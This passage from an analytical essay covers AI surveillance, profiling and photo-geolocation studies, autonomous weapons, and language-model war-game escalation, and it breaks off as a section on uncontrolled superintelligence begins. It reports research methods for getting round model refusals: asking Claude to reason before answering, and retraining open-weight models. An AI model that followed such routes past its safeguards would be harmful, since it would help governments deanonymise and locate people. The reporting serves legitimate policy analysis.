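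A second task is inferring what someone is like. In *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) had a team of four AI agents profile 250 Reddit users from their posts. The agents fetched posts in batches, extracted personal details and reconciled contradictions. The system produced about 86 details per user, including occupations, health conditions and relationships. One user's worry about fitting into a small sports car, for example, hinted at his height. Two of the researchers checked a random sample of 1,000 inferences. The system had rated the great majority as confident, and the researchers agreed with all of those. But they did not know who the users were, so they could judge only whether the posts supported an inference, not whether it was true. The researchers estimated that the system worked more than 120 times as fast as human profilers,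 at a fiftieth of the cost.

Photographs can also reveal where people are. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 13 models and 268 people without special training could locate 500 photographs taken around California, many of them staged selfies and views of private homes. GPT-5 came within about 560 metres, close enough for Californian law to treat the location as sensitive, in 17% of cases, compared with 6% for the people. *Not Where You Think* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, leaving out famous landmarks and anything that plainly stated the location. Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, placed 26% within a kilometre and 58% within 25 kilometres, at a cost of about 17 cents a picture.

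All these experiments used models that better ones have since overtaken, so the results are more likely to understate what a government could do now than to overstate it. The costs are striking even so. At $4 each, trying to identify ten million anonymous writers would cost $40 million, which is well within the budget of a medium-sized country's police. (That leaves out the cost of getting the data, which may be the larger part.)

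Developers may not be able to prevent this by making their models refuse. Anthropic's Claude models gave no usable address for most of the Californian photographs. But when Luo and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to reason through the visual clues first, it answered 94% of the cases it had previously left unanswered, although few of those answers were precise. Text is even harder to police. Lermen and colleagues doubt that developers can block attacks like theirs, because each step looks like an ordinary request to summarise, search or rank. A government with an open-weight model can also retrain it to stop refusing.

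AI can also help the people being watched. Shi and colleagues built a tool that alters the few small details that reveal where a photograph was taken, so that the picture seems to come from somewhere else. The tool reduced the share of photographs that Gemini could place within a kilometre of their true location from 26% to 4%. This protects people who edit their pictures before posting them, but not people recorded by police street cameras.

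Errors are a more serious difficulty for the argument, because a search of a whole population mostly covers innocent people. Suppose a government wants to find 5,000 protest organisers among 50 million adults, using software that recognises 90% of organisers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The software will flag 4,500 organisers and about 500,000 other people, so fewer than one in a hundred people on the list will be organisers. Further analysis can shorten such a list, and AI makes that analysis cheap. Lermen and colleagues simulated searches in which only one account in 10,000 had a match. Their system still found about 9% of the true matches, and nine out of ten matches it reported were correct.

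How much the remaining errors matter depends on the government. Police who must justify each arrest to a judge can do little with a list that is mostly wrong, but a government that can take away half a million people's passports without a hearing may find it quite useful. Inaccuracy therefore restrains governments that are already restrained in other ways, and may do little to protect people from the worst ones.

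### Which governments benefit

Governments of every kind have bought AI surveillance. Steven Feldstein, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, published the first broad index of it in 2019 and found such systems in 75 of 176 countries. The update, Feldstein (2022), *AI & Big Data Global Surveillance Index (2022 updated)*, found them in at least 97 of 179. Public facial recognition was the most common kind, found in 78 countries, and 38 countries had software for monitoring social media. Of the 97 countries, 52 were democracies, according to Feldstein (2022), *Global Struggle Over AI Surveillance*.

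The index predates the spread of language models, so it is now mostly of historical interest. It also doesn't distinguish between legitimate and illegitimate uses, so it counts a system for catching car thieves the same way as a system for catching dissidents. It shows that democracies want the technology too, but not whether they use it in the same ways as other governments.

A government may also own a surveillance system that does not work well. Feldstein interviewed staff at public security agencies around the world and, Olvera reports, found that agencies often exaggerate how powerful their systems are. Even good software is less useful when departments will not share data with one another. These problems count against the premise that any government with data and compute will gain. However, the exaggeration may itself discourage protest if people believe it.

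The most careful test of whether facial recognition works as a means of control comes from China. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) combined news data on local unrest with police contracts for facial recognition in each prefecture. Comparing prefectures that had the software with those that didn't would mislead, because police buy more of it after protests. The study therefore used the weather, which affects how likely protests are, particularly on days when people are already protesting elsewhere in the country, but isn't affected by police purchases. It tested whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where police had already bought more facial recognition.

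A prefecture with one standard deviation more of the software, a fairly large difference, had about a quarter less unrest in response to protest-friendly weather. Where police had also bought high-resolution cameras, the reduction was about 50 percent. Neither cameras alone nor AI bought by other branches of local government had this effect, so the result is less likely to reflect only that some places are richer or better run. The main estimate is rather imprecise, and police forces that buy the software may also do other things to prevent protest. Beraja and colleagues do not think that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

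Their data also show that a year after buying the software, police departments were hiring fewer people, and more of those they hired worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is what one would expect if software does some of the surveillance and people interpret the results. But the change is marginal. In Xinjiang, the most closely watched region of China, the authorities recruited very large numbers of police while they installed the cameras.

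A later study of trade, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025), is more useful for the question of who holds the technology. It covers 1,636 deals for surveillance AI, mostly facial recognition, between 2008 and 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. Chinese exports, unlike American ones, went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. Those governments were more likely to buy from China in years of domestic unrest.

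The economists then tracked election quality in the buying countries, using an index that covers such things as whether the opposition could run freely and whether the media were biased. Election quality declined in autocracies and weak democracies that bought more Chinese surveillance AI during periods of high unrest. It declined by a similar amount in those that bought from the United States, although that estimate is much less certain. Mature democracies that bought from China showed no consistent decline.

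The data are consistent with the view that the technology is safe in a mature democracy and that the supplier's nationality hardly matters, and they are hard to reconcile with the strong reading, on which every holder is equally dangerous. But they are weak evidence about cause. A president who intends to rig the next election may buy cameras and harass the opposition for the same reason, and elections might have got just as bad without the cameras. Beraja and colleagues suggest that the imports and the decline may both result from a government's move towards tighter control. Each comparison also covers fewer than 50 countries. An index of elections would not detect surveillance in a democracy that continued to hold fair votes while its police kept files on everyone who attended a demonstration.

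The study does weaken the hope that a poor or technically backward state will be unable to carry out mass surveillance. Such a state can buy a finished system from abroad, as Myanmar and Ethiopia did from the Chinese company Geedge. It needs some compute to run a language model on the data it collects, but far less than it would need to train one.

### What developers and journalists have found

Reports by AI companies give some idea of how officials and contractors use language models. Besides the sales pitches for a tool to monitor protests abroad, OpenAI reported in October 2025 that a user wanted help with a proposal to compare travel bookings with police records and warn when Uyghurs and other people labelled high-risk were travelling. In February 2026 it reported that the user of an account linked to Chinese law enforcement had asked ChatGPT to edit progress reports on a campaign against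 critics of the government. In these cases people mostly used ChatGPT to design, sell or write about surveillance and repression, and OpenAI did not find anyone using it to read intercepted messages.

Anthropic's report of November 2025 is more direct evidence for the labour argument. It describes how hackers used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. Anthropic judged that the hackers were working for the Chinese state, and estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few decision points. This was espionage against selected targets, not surveillance of a population, but it shows how few people an intelligence operation may now need.

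Such reports give a biased picture of who uses AI for surveillance. They miss any ministry that runs an open-weight model, and they cover only breaches of a company's rules. A friendly government that monitors people under a contract is a customer, so its work will not appear in a report on misuse.

Evidence about democratic governments comes more from journalists. Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, so that it could revoke the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. The same month, the Guardian, working with two Israeli outlets, reported that Israel's signals intelligence unit had been training a language model on intercepted Palestinian calls and messages, so that officers could ask it questions about the people they were monitoring. Neither foreign students in America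 nor Palestinians in the West Bank can vote for the government that watches them. Elections and courts mainly protect a democracy's own citizens, and it may treat everyone else much as an autocracy would.

Governments also use AI to monitor their own citizens. Police in England and Wales scanned nearly 4.7 million faces with live facial recognition in 2024, checking passers-by against lists of wanted people. A search for wanted people has a narrower purpose than a search for dissidents, but police could switch from one to the other by loading a different list.

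### Purchased data and public places

US surveillance law has a well-known gap. The Fourth Amendment requires a warrant for most searches, but in the 1970s the Supreme Court held that the amendment does not protect information people have handed to a third party, such as the numbers they dial or their bank records. The Court made an exception in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), ruling that police generally need a warrant to obtain a week or more of a person's location records from a phone company.

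*Carpenter* concerned records that the police had forced a company to hand over. Government lawyers have argued that the ruling doesn't apply when an agency buys similar records that are for sale to anyone, a position the Defense Intelligence Agency gave the Senate in 2021. A 1986 federal statute bars phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it doesn't cover a data broker that got someone's location data from a weather app. So an agency that would need a judge's permission to get the records from a phone company can buy much the same information from a broker without that permission.

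In 2024 the House of Representatives passed a bill to close this gap, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, but the Senate never voted on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei still described the gap as part of current law and called for closing it. The gap is one of Anthropic's reasons for refusing to let its models do mass domestic surveillance. Amodei points out that the gap is older than AI. AI adds the ability to use the purchased data at scale. An analyst with a billion location records could look up a few suspects, while a model can try to work out where the owner of every phone in the file sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. American law mostly regulates how the government obtains information and puts far fewer limits on what it may infer from information it already holds.

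Public places raise a similar problem. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), police followed a suspect's car using a hidden radio beeper, and the Supreme Court held that this was not a search, because anyone on the road could have seen where the car went. Likewise, federal wiretapping law protects a spoken conversation only if the speakers could reasonably expect it to be private, which people talking on a crowded pavement may not. These rules did little harm when people had to do the following and listening. But if every street had cameras and microphones, and software identified the faces and transcribed the speech, the same rules would allow a government to record nearly everything that people do and say outdoors.

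The *Knotts* opinion left open whether different principles would apply if police used such methods as a dragnet. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled 8–7 against a programme in which aeroplanes had photographed most of Baltimore throughout the day, because the police could reconstruct almost anyone's movements. The European Union's AI Act goes further. It prohibits building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately scraping the internet, and it allows police to use live facial recognition in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing child. But the Act does not apply to national security, which is where a government would be most likely to place a programme for watching its opponents.

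The claim that old legal limits no longer bind governments is fair for American law on purchased data and partly fair for the law on public places, but it is too strong in general. Elsewhere, legislators and judges have written limits that do not depend on labour being scarce. A government without independent courts could ignore those limits, so the law is one of the clearest ways in which the danger depends on who controls the AI.

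### Records that changed hands

Even good laws protect people only while a government that obeys them controls the records. In the 1930s the Netherlands had one of the most thorough population registers in Europe. Each resident had a card that listed their religion and was transferred when they moved to another municipality. Dutch officials had built the system for ordinary administration. Germany invaded in May 1940, and early the next year the occupiers ordered all Jews to register. Local offices already had most of the information needed to check who had complied. Jacobus Lentz, the civil servant in charge of the registers, then produced an identity card that was exceptionally hard to forge.

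About three quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died in the Holocaust, compared with roughly 40% in Belgium and a quarter in France. Besides the register, historians point to the country's German civilian administration with strong SS influence, its cooperative bureaucracy and its lack of places to hide. But people at the time thought the cards mattered a great deal. In March 1943 members of the resistance set fire to the Amsterdam registry, but destroyed only part of it. Most of them were killed for it. A year later British aircraft bombed the building in The Hague that held the central file of identity cards.

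One lesson people draw is that governments should not record sensitive facts such as religion. That was sound advice when a fact had to be recorded for anybody to find it. The profiling experiment on Reddit suggests that it protects people less now, because a later government could infer many such facts from ordinary messages that nobody thought sensitive when they were written. As models improve, they can infer more from old archives, which benefits whoever controls the archives by then. Even if the current government behaves well, nobody can vouch for every government that will control the archives after it.

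In Afghanistan, for example, American forces and the Afghan government they supported spent years collecting fingerprints, iris scans and photographs, partly to tell insurgents from civilians and partly to stop commanders from drawing pay for soldiers who did not exist. The payroll system for the army and police held around half a million records, which included the names of relatives and of the elders who had vouched for each recruit. When the government fell in August 2021, the Taliban took over ministries that used such systems and seized some of the handheld scanners. It is hard to tell how far they have used the data to hunt former soldiers and officials, because they also had informers, paper files and neighbours to ask.

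Some of the scanners ended up on eBay, where a group of German security researchers bought several in 2022. One, which cost $68, still contained the names, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans of 2,632 people, most of them from Afghanistan and Iraq.

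## Autonomous weapons: what AI changes for any army

Armies, like secret police, need many people. Soldiers' deaths make wars unpopular, and soldiers sometimes refuse to fire. Weapons that find and attack targets by themselves would weaken both restraints, whichever government owned them. People who consider such weapons dangerous in any army's hands also argue that the machines will attack the wrong people whichever army uses them, and that armed groups can afford the parts. How convincing these arguments are depends on how much a weapon decides by itself and what kind of AI it uses.

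### How much the machine decides

In the least autonomous arrangement, software may find a target and aim, but a person approves each strike. A supervised system attacks unless a person vetoes the attack in time. Many warships can defend themselves against missiles this way, because a missile may arrive before a sailor has identified it. In a fully autonomous system, nobody approves the attack or can call it off. Supervised and fully autonomous systems both count as autonomous weapons, since neither needs a person's approval to attack.

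*Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. Some autonomous weapons use no AI. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) describes the Israeli Harpy, which circles over an area until it detects a radar and then crashes into it. The Harpy detects the radar's signals, so it doesn't have to recognise anything by sight. AI extends the method to targets that do have to be recognised by sight, such as trucks and people.

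The boundaries are unclear in practice. Someone who has to approve a target every few seconds may have no more real control than a supervisor with a veto. Simmons-Edler and colleagues complain that "human-in-the-loop", the usual phrase for human approval, increasingly means that an operator presses a "go" button with little idea of what the weapon is doing or why. A pilot may also select a truck on the screen and leave the last few hundred metres to software. If the software loses the truck behind some trees and locks on to another one, no human has selected the new target.

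### Small models in drones, large ones at headquarters

The drones now in combat use vision models that are much smaller than frontier models like Claude or GPT, although much of the public dispute assumes that the AI in a weapon is a frontier model. A vision model marks anything in the camera's pictures that resembles the tanks, trucks or soldiers in its training images, and scores how good each match is. Other software steers the drone towards the marked object. Oleksii Hetman, a Ukrainian military analyst quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, describes the process in similar terms and adds that the system doesn't understand the situation as an operator does.

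A vision model of this kind may consist of a few million to tens of millions of numbers. Russia's Lancet, an attack drone that tracks its target by itself, carries a small Nvidia computer, the Jetson TX2, which has at most eight gigabytes of memory. The open-weight language model Kimi K3 is about 350 times the size of that memory. A drone could send its pictures to a data centre that runs a large model, but only over a radio link, and armies are putting AI into drones largely because the enemy jams that link.

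Armies use language models mainly to process intelligence rather than to control weapons. Ukraine's Griselda system processes intercepted Russian communications, and its founder says it does 99% of the transcription and analysis that people used to do. American forces used the Maven Smart System to help identify targets in Iran between February and April 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. Maven combines images and other intelligence for headquarters staff, and its maker has added language models to it. A commander could personally approve every strike and still depend on a list of targets drawn up by software. Anthropic refuses to let the Pentagon use Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but that use hardly exists yet, while armies already commonly use language models to prepare human decisions.

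### The record in Ukraine

Jamming explains much of the progress toward autonomous weapons since 2023. A pilot steers an ordinary attack drone by watching its camera feed and loses control if the enemy drowns out the radio signal. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable instead, which nobody can jam but which limits where they can fly. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* points out that an autonomous weapon would need neither radio nor cable.

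The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that in June 2025, drones with machine vision could home in on a target after losing contact with the pilot but could not tell targets apart without human help. According to the war-reporting site Trench Art, Ukrainian units began using AI guidance on a large scale in 2025 for short-range quadcopters and extended it to longer-range winged drones in 2026.

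Software that steers a drone through its final approach has raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%, so one or two drones can do what used to take eight or nine. These are the best figures, and they come from interviews that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, held with dozens of Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers, as summarised in The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots*. One company sells such a module for $50 to $100. But a Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that the AI targeting his unit tested was still raw and performed badly with vehicles on uneven ground.

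All of this helps a weapon to reach a target that a person has chosen. CSIS found no Ukrainian system that could find, select and attack targets entirely by itself. Its report *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* notes that the Ukrainian military uses "autonomous" interchangeably with "unmanned", which makes the military's announcements hard to interpret. The Hornet drone comes closer. According to an analyst cited in Teslova (2026), *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*, Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where software trained on thousands of hours of footage directs them onto Russian equipment as they find it. The Hornet is an autonomous weapon if nobody approves the final dive, but published accounts do not make clear whether anyone does.

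Russia seems to have gone further. Ukrainian technicians who took apart captured V2U drones found none of the radio parts an operator would need to control one, but enough computing power to run vision software. The drones also appeared to choose their own targets and to coordinate in groups using painted markings. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concludes that Russia has probably used a fully autonomous weapon in combat, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. Other experts still said in November 2026 that there was no evidence of such weapons in use, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Ukrainian technicians have an interest in making Russian weapons look reckless, but a missing radio is fairly good physical evidence that nobody could have called off the attack. It is weaker evidence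 of how the drone chose its target.

A democracy and an autocracy have therefore moved in the same direction for the same reason, which fits the view that the danger is structural. But they have not moved equally far or been equally tolerant of mistakes.

### Misidentified targets

In March 2003 an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the operators, who had about a minute to decide, accepted the classification. Ten days later another Patriot battery killed an American navy pilot. A rich, well-trained army made this kind of mistake twice in two weeks with people at the controls.

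Newer systems have similar trouble with context. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told NPR that the risk of misidentification is "incredibly high" because the technology does not understand a situation as people do. This is a serious defect because the law of war requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take feasible precautions. Identifying a truck in an image helps with the first duty but hardly at all with the others.

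How many civilians die also depends on where a commander sends the weapon. Suppose the software recognises 80% of military vehicles and mistakes 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones. On a track near the front, where 95% of vehicles are military, a fleet of drones that encountered 1,000 vehicles would attack about 760 military vehicles and 1 civilian one. On a supply road through a town, where only 5% are military, the same fleet would attack about 40 military vehicles and 19 civilian ones. An army with strict *rules of engagement*, the orders on when its forces may attack, could avoid most of the harm by keeping the drones off the supply road.

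Defenders of autonomous weapons also argue that they could save civilians. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets out their case that soldiers commit war crimes out of fear, anger and exhaustion, which machines don't feel. If autonomous weapons killed fewer innocent people than soldiers do, banning them would be hard to justify. The higher hit rates of drones in Ukraine offer limited support for this argument. A drone that hits what its pilot aimed at is less likely to hit a house by mistake, but hit rates don't measure whether the pilot or the software chose the right target. Software also repeats a mistake more widely than one frightened soldier does, because every drone that uses a faulty vision model has the same fault.

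Unreliability is therefore a risk for every army, but the size of the risk depends heavily on which army has the weapons. The evidence does not show that the risk is unacceptable when the most careful army uses them in the most suitable place, such as on a warship firing at missiles over open sea.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that autonomous weapons would make war more likely even if they complied with military ethics and killed no more civilians than human soldiers would. A government that sends machines loses fewer of its own people, so it faces less opposition at home. Invading a much weaker country becomes easier to justify to voters. Equally matched countries are more tempted to engage in small clashes, some of which may grow into larger wars. These effects get stronger as the weapons improve, and total deaths could rise even if each war killed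 fewer people, because there would be more wars. The weaker side, unable to kill the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism against the invader's civilians.

The War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires an American president to end "hostilities" after 60 days unless Congress authorises them. When the 2011 air campaign in Libya passed that limit, the Obama administration argued that it did not amount to hostilities, partly because there were no American ground troops and little danger of American casualties. On that reasoning, a president could use autonomous weapons to fight a war without Congress's authorisation for as long as there was money to fund it.

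The argument may apply more to democracies than to dictatorships. The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine now kills or seriously wounds more Russian soldiers than Russia can recruit, yet the Russian government has kept fighting. Casualties cause problems for that government too, and its partial mobilisation in 2022 drove hundreds of thousands of men abroad. But a government that has to win elections probably has more to gain from replacing its soldiers with autonomous weapons, which would also remove more of the restraint that casualties put on it.

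Replacing people with machines can also make it easier not to fight. After Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing about 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might well have decided differently if a pilot had died.

Supporters of these weapons also point to deterrence. If fewer casualties make it easier to attack, they also make it easier to defend, and a country that can threaten to destroy an invasion force with drones may never have to do it. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which set out in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones within two years, was meant to deter China with weapons cheap enough to lose. It is uncertain whether drones help defenders more than attackers, and that may change as the technology develops.

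Ukraine is the strongest case for the defenders. Small drones cause about 80% of battlefield casualties, and Russian advances largely stalled in 2026. In the first three months of that year, Ukrainian ground robots carried out more than 22,000 missions, many of which would otherwise have exposed soldiers to attack. Ukraine has far fewer people than Russia, so it is hard to argue that it should have done without these machines. However, people piloted most of the drones behind the casualty figure, so the figure is better evidence for cheap drones than for autonomous ones. Russia uses them too, and it is unclear which country would have been hurt more by a ban that both obeyed.

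Simmons-Edler and colleagues want armies to keep a substantial number of people on the battlefield, working alongside the machines, and to publish what their weapons can do and how they perform. They do not propose giving up military AI, but their plan would deliberately keep soldiers' lives at risk, which a government at war is unlikely to welcome.

### Fingers on the button

Amodei worries that a drone army could have too few "fingers on the button". One person, or a handful, might operate it without needing anyone else to carry out their orders, and could use it against their own country as easily as against an enemy. Dictators have usually had to worry about whether their troops would shoot, a worry that drones would remove. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and surrounded the Russian parliament with troops and tanks, but officers of the KGB's Alpha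 unit declined to storm the building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Nuclear weapons already give a few people enormous power, but a president can't use them to control a capital without destroying it. Armed drones can target individuals and leave buildings intact. Combined with the surveillance described in the previous section, they could let a small group find and kill its opponents.

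No army has such a force today. In December 2024, Ukraine carried out one of the first assaults without infantry, near the village of Lyptsi, but operators controlled the ground robots by hand. Drone units also need people to arm, charge, transport and repair the machines. Fewer people are needed over time, since Ukrainian operators increasingly give a task to a group of drones instead of piloting each one. Support staff are also a weaker safeguard than soldiers. Mechanics could cripple a long campaign by refusing to work, but a coup may take only a few days, and the plotters could use drones that someone had already armed for another purpose.

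A country could protect itself by dividing its drones between several commands, or by building them to work only with codes from more than one branch of government. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also call for safeguards against sabotage, since an outsider who took over the software could use the drones too. These measures require a government willing to limit its own power. The danger is therefore greater under a ruler who faces no courts or elections, but it is still holder-independent on the threshold reading if even a democracy can't be sure that its next leader will respect the safeguards.

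### Cheap parts and armed groups

The Ukrainian armed forces bought 10,000 AI-equipped drones in 2024, out of a total production of about two million. At $100 each, guidance modules for that many drones would cost $1 million. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition system, fits into a box the size of a bar of soap, and its makers trained it on publicly available data. Russia obtained the Lancet's Nvidia computer, a Western product, despite sanctions. A buyer who needs a few dozen such computers would be harder to stop than one who needs thousands. Simmons-Edler and colleagues consider the spread of these weapons inevitable and attempts to restrict the hardware and software futile.

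Armed groups learned to use drones long before AI guidance became cheap. Islamic State dropped grenades from modified hobby drones during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017. Its pilots had to stay within radio range, and jamming could bring the drones down. Autonomy would remove both weaknesses, which matters for airports, stadiums and other places that rely partly on jamming for defence. Before the November 2026 talks in Geneva, the UN human rights office warned that autonomous weapons that target people could become increasingly accessible to armed groups and criminals unless governments prohibit them.

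Such groups still need explosives, a place to work and someone who can assemble the parts. They lack the factories and data centres that, in Ferguson's view, will keep the largest powers ahead in drone warfare. But a terrorist group doesn't have to win a war, and one that wants to kill civilians doesn't need software that can tell them from soldiers. The numerical reading fits this case well, though the danger also depends on who has the means, since most people who could build such a weapon don't want to.

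### Language models in war games

Researchers have tested how language models would behave if governments relied on them for advice in a crisis. An early experiment, which *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes, put five models in charge of eight imaginary countries for 14 simulated days. The models chose from 27 actions, from negotiation to attack. Each game started with a neutral situation, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five models escalated at first, in no predictable pattern, and none de-escalated over a game. *Managing Escalation* repeated the experiment with two simple, non-technical changes and got substantially less escalation, which suggests that the results depend a good deal on how the user sets up the model.

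In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers against each other in 21 games. Each turn, the models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. GPT-5.2 used them in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved some concession.

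Neither experiment shows whether the advice depends on which country receives it. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested this with real countries. Experts wrote 151 scenarios. In 76 of them, a nuclear-armed state in a crisis could do nothing, threaten or use conventional force, or threaten or use nuclear weapons. Eight American and Chinese models recommended a choice for one country at a time, answering every version of every question five times, for about 380,000 answers.

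In the crisis scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31% of answers when they advised North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often for North Korea, but Claude chose them more often for France and Pakistan. Some of these differences may reflect real policy, since Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. In a smaller sample where the models could also reject all the options, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

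The developer's nationality predicted much less. GLM chose nuclear options most often (23%) and ERNIE least often (8%), and both models are Chinese. The five attempts at a crisis question also agreed only 43% of the time, and in 24% of cases a model chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. An army could therefore learn very little about a model from one cautious answer.

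Actual nuclear use made up less than 2% of answers in this test, far below the rates in Payne's games. The rates differ partly because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with a 2% chance of using one each turn would do so at least once in about 28% of games lasting 16 turns, roughly the average length of Payne's. The rest of the difference may come from his rules, which rewarded winning and offered many more kinds of nuclear action. Jensen and colleagues did not put their questions to human experts, so their results cannot show that the models are more dangerous than the advisers a president already has. Newer models have since replaced those used in all these studies, and a language model's advice in a game is not evidence about the vision model in a drone.

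### Directive 3000.09

The best-known national rule on autonomous weapons is the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023, according to *Warfare* (2026). Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who decides where and when to release a weapon, knowing how it behaves, may have exercised enough judgment, even if the weapon then picks the target. The directive therefore doesn't require a person to approve each strike, though many people think it does.

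The directive works mainly by requiring senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development begins and again before the military uses them. They consider testing, reliability and compliance with the law of war, among other things. Some systems are exempt, notably supervised ones that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need. The 2023 version kept this structure, clarified which weapons need review, set up a working group to advise the reviewers and added the department's principles for the ethical use of AI.

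*Warfare* favours reasonable limits on use over a pre-emptive ban, and the directive is close to that position. Its weakness is that it is only a department policy, so a secretary of defense can rewrite it without a vote in Congress, although Congress has required the department to report changes. The directive supports the reply that armies differ, since an army with compulsory testing should make fewer mistakes than one without. It does little about wars becoming easier to start or about how many people control the weapons, because the people who approve the weapons work for the people who would use them.

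### The talks in Geneva

International talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Existing law applies to autonomous weapons, but the convention has no rules specific to them. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

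New rules have wide support. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly passed *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) by 164 votes to 6. In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on a text that defines the weapons, according to AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour of moving to negotiations and accused Russia and the United States of weakening the text. The two countries' delegations removed a requirement that a person check AI-identified targets before a strike, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*.

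The convention's review conference opened on 16 November 2026, and Russia held up the first day by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiating binding rules, but the conference ended on 21 November with a weaker agreement, after a night of argument over a few words. Over the next two years, the expert group is to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation*, 2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement but conceded that the glass could look half empty (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026).

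About 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Reuters' *Nations agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. Washington proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines instead. RBC-Ukraine, citing the Guardian, reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, although NPR listed France and Germany among the countries that wanted a timetable for binding rules. Ukraine, China and Iran said they supported a new protocol or were open to one.

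The main opponents are countries that make these weapons and expect to use them, as the structural reading would predict. This division does not match the one between democracies and autocracies. China's openness may not require it to give up much, because in a 2022 proposal it reserved the term "unacceptable" for weapons with several extreme features at once, including that nobody could switch them off after launch. Hardly any army would want such a weapon. As recently as 2025, China preferred national guidelines or existing law, as did the United States, Russia and India, according to Amnesty International in KSL's *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags*.

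A government can vote against new rules and still intend to keep people in charge. In December 2025 the General Assembly voted 118 to 9 to demand human control over nuclear command systems, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Britain, France and Russia voted against, though all four have said that people will keep control of decisions to use their nuclear weapons. They may distrust a promise that nobody can verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs human approval may differ from one that doesn't by only a few lines of software.

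Some observers and former military officials want willing states to negotiate outside the convention, where no single country could block a treaty. Campaigners against landmines took this route in 1997, and more than 160 countries joined the resulting ban, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Poland, Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania moved to leave it because they feared a Russian attack.

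## AI systems that no holder controls

Surveillance software and attack drones are dangerous largely because they do what their holders want. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president, worry about AI that would not do what its holders want. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they discuss *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds one with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die, including the builders. Their claim comes close to the strong reading of holder-independence, according to which replacing one holder with another makes no difference.

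### The argument and its main premise

The argument has five premises:

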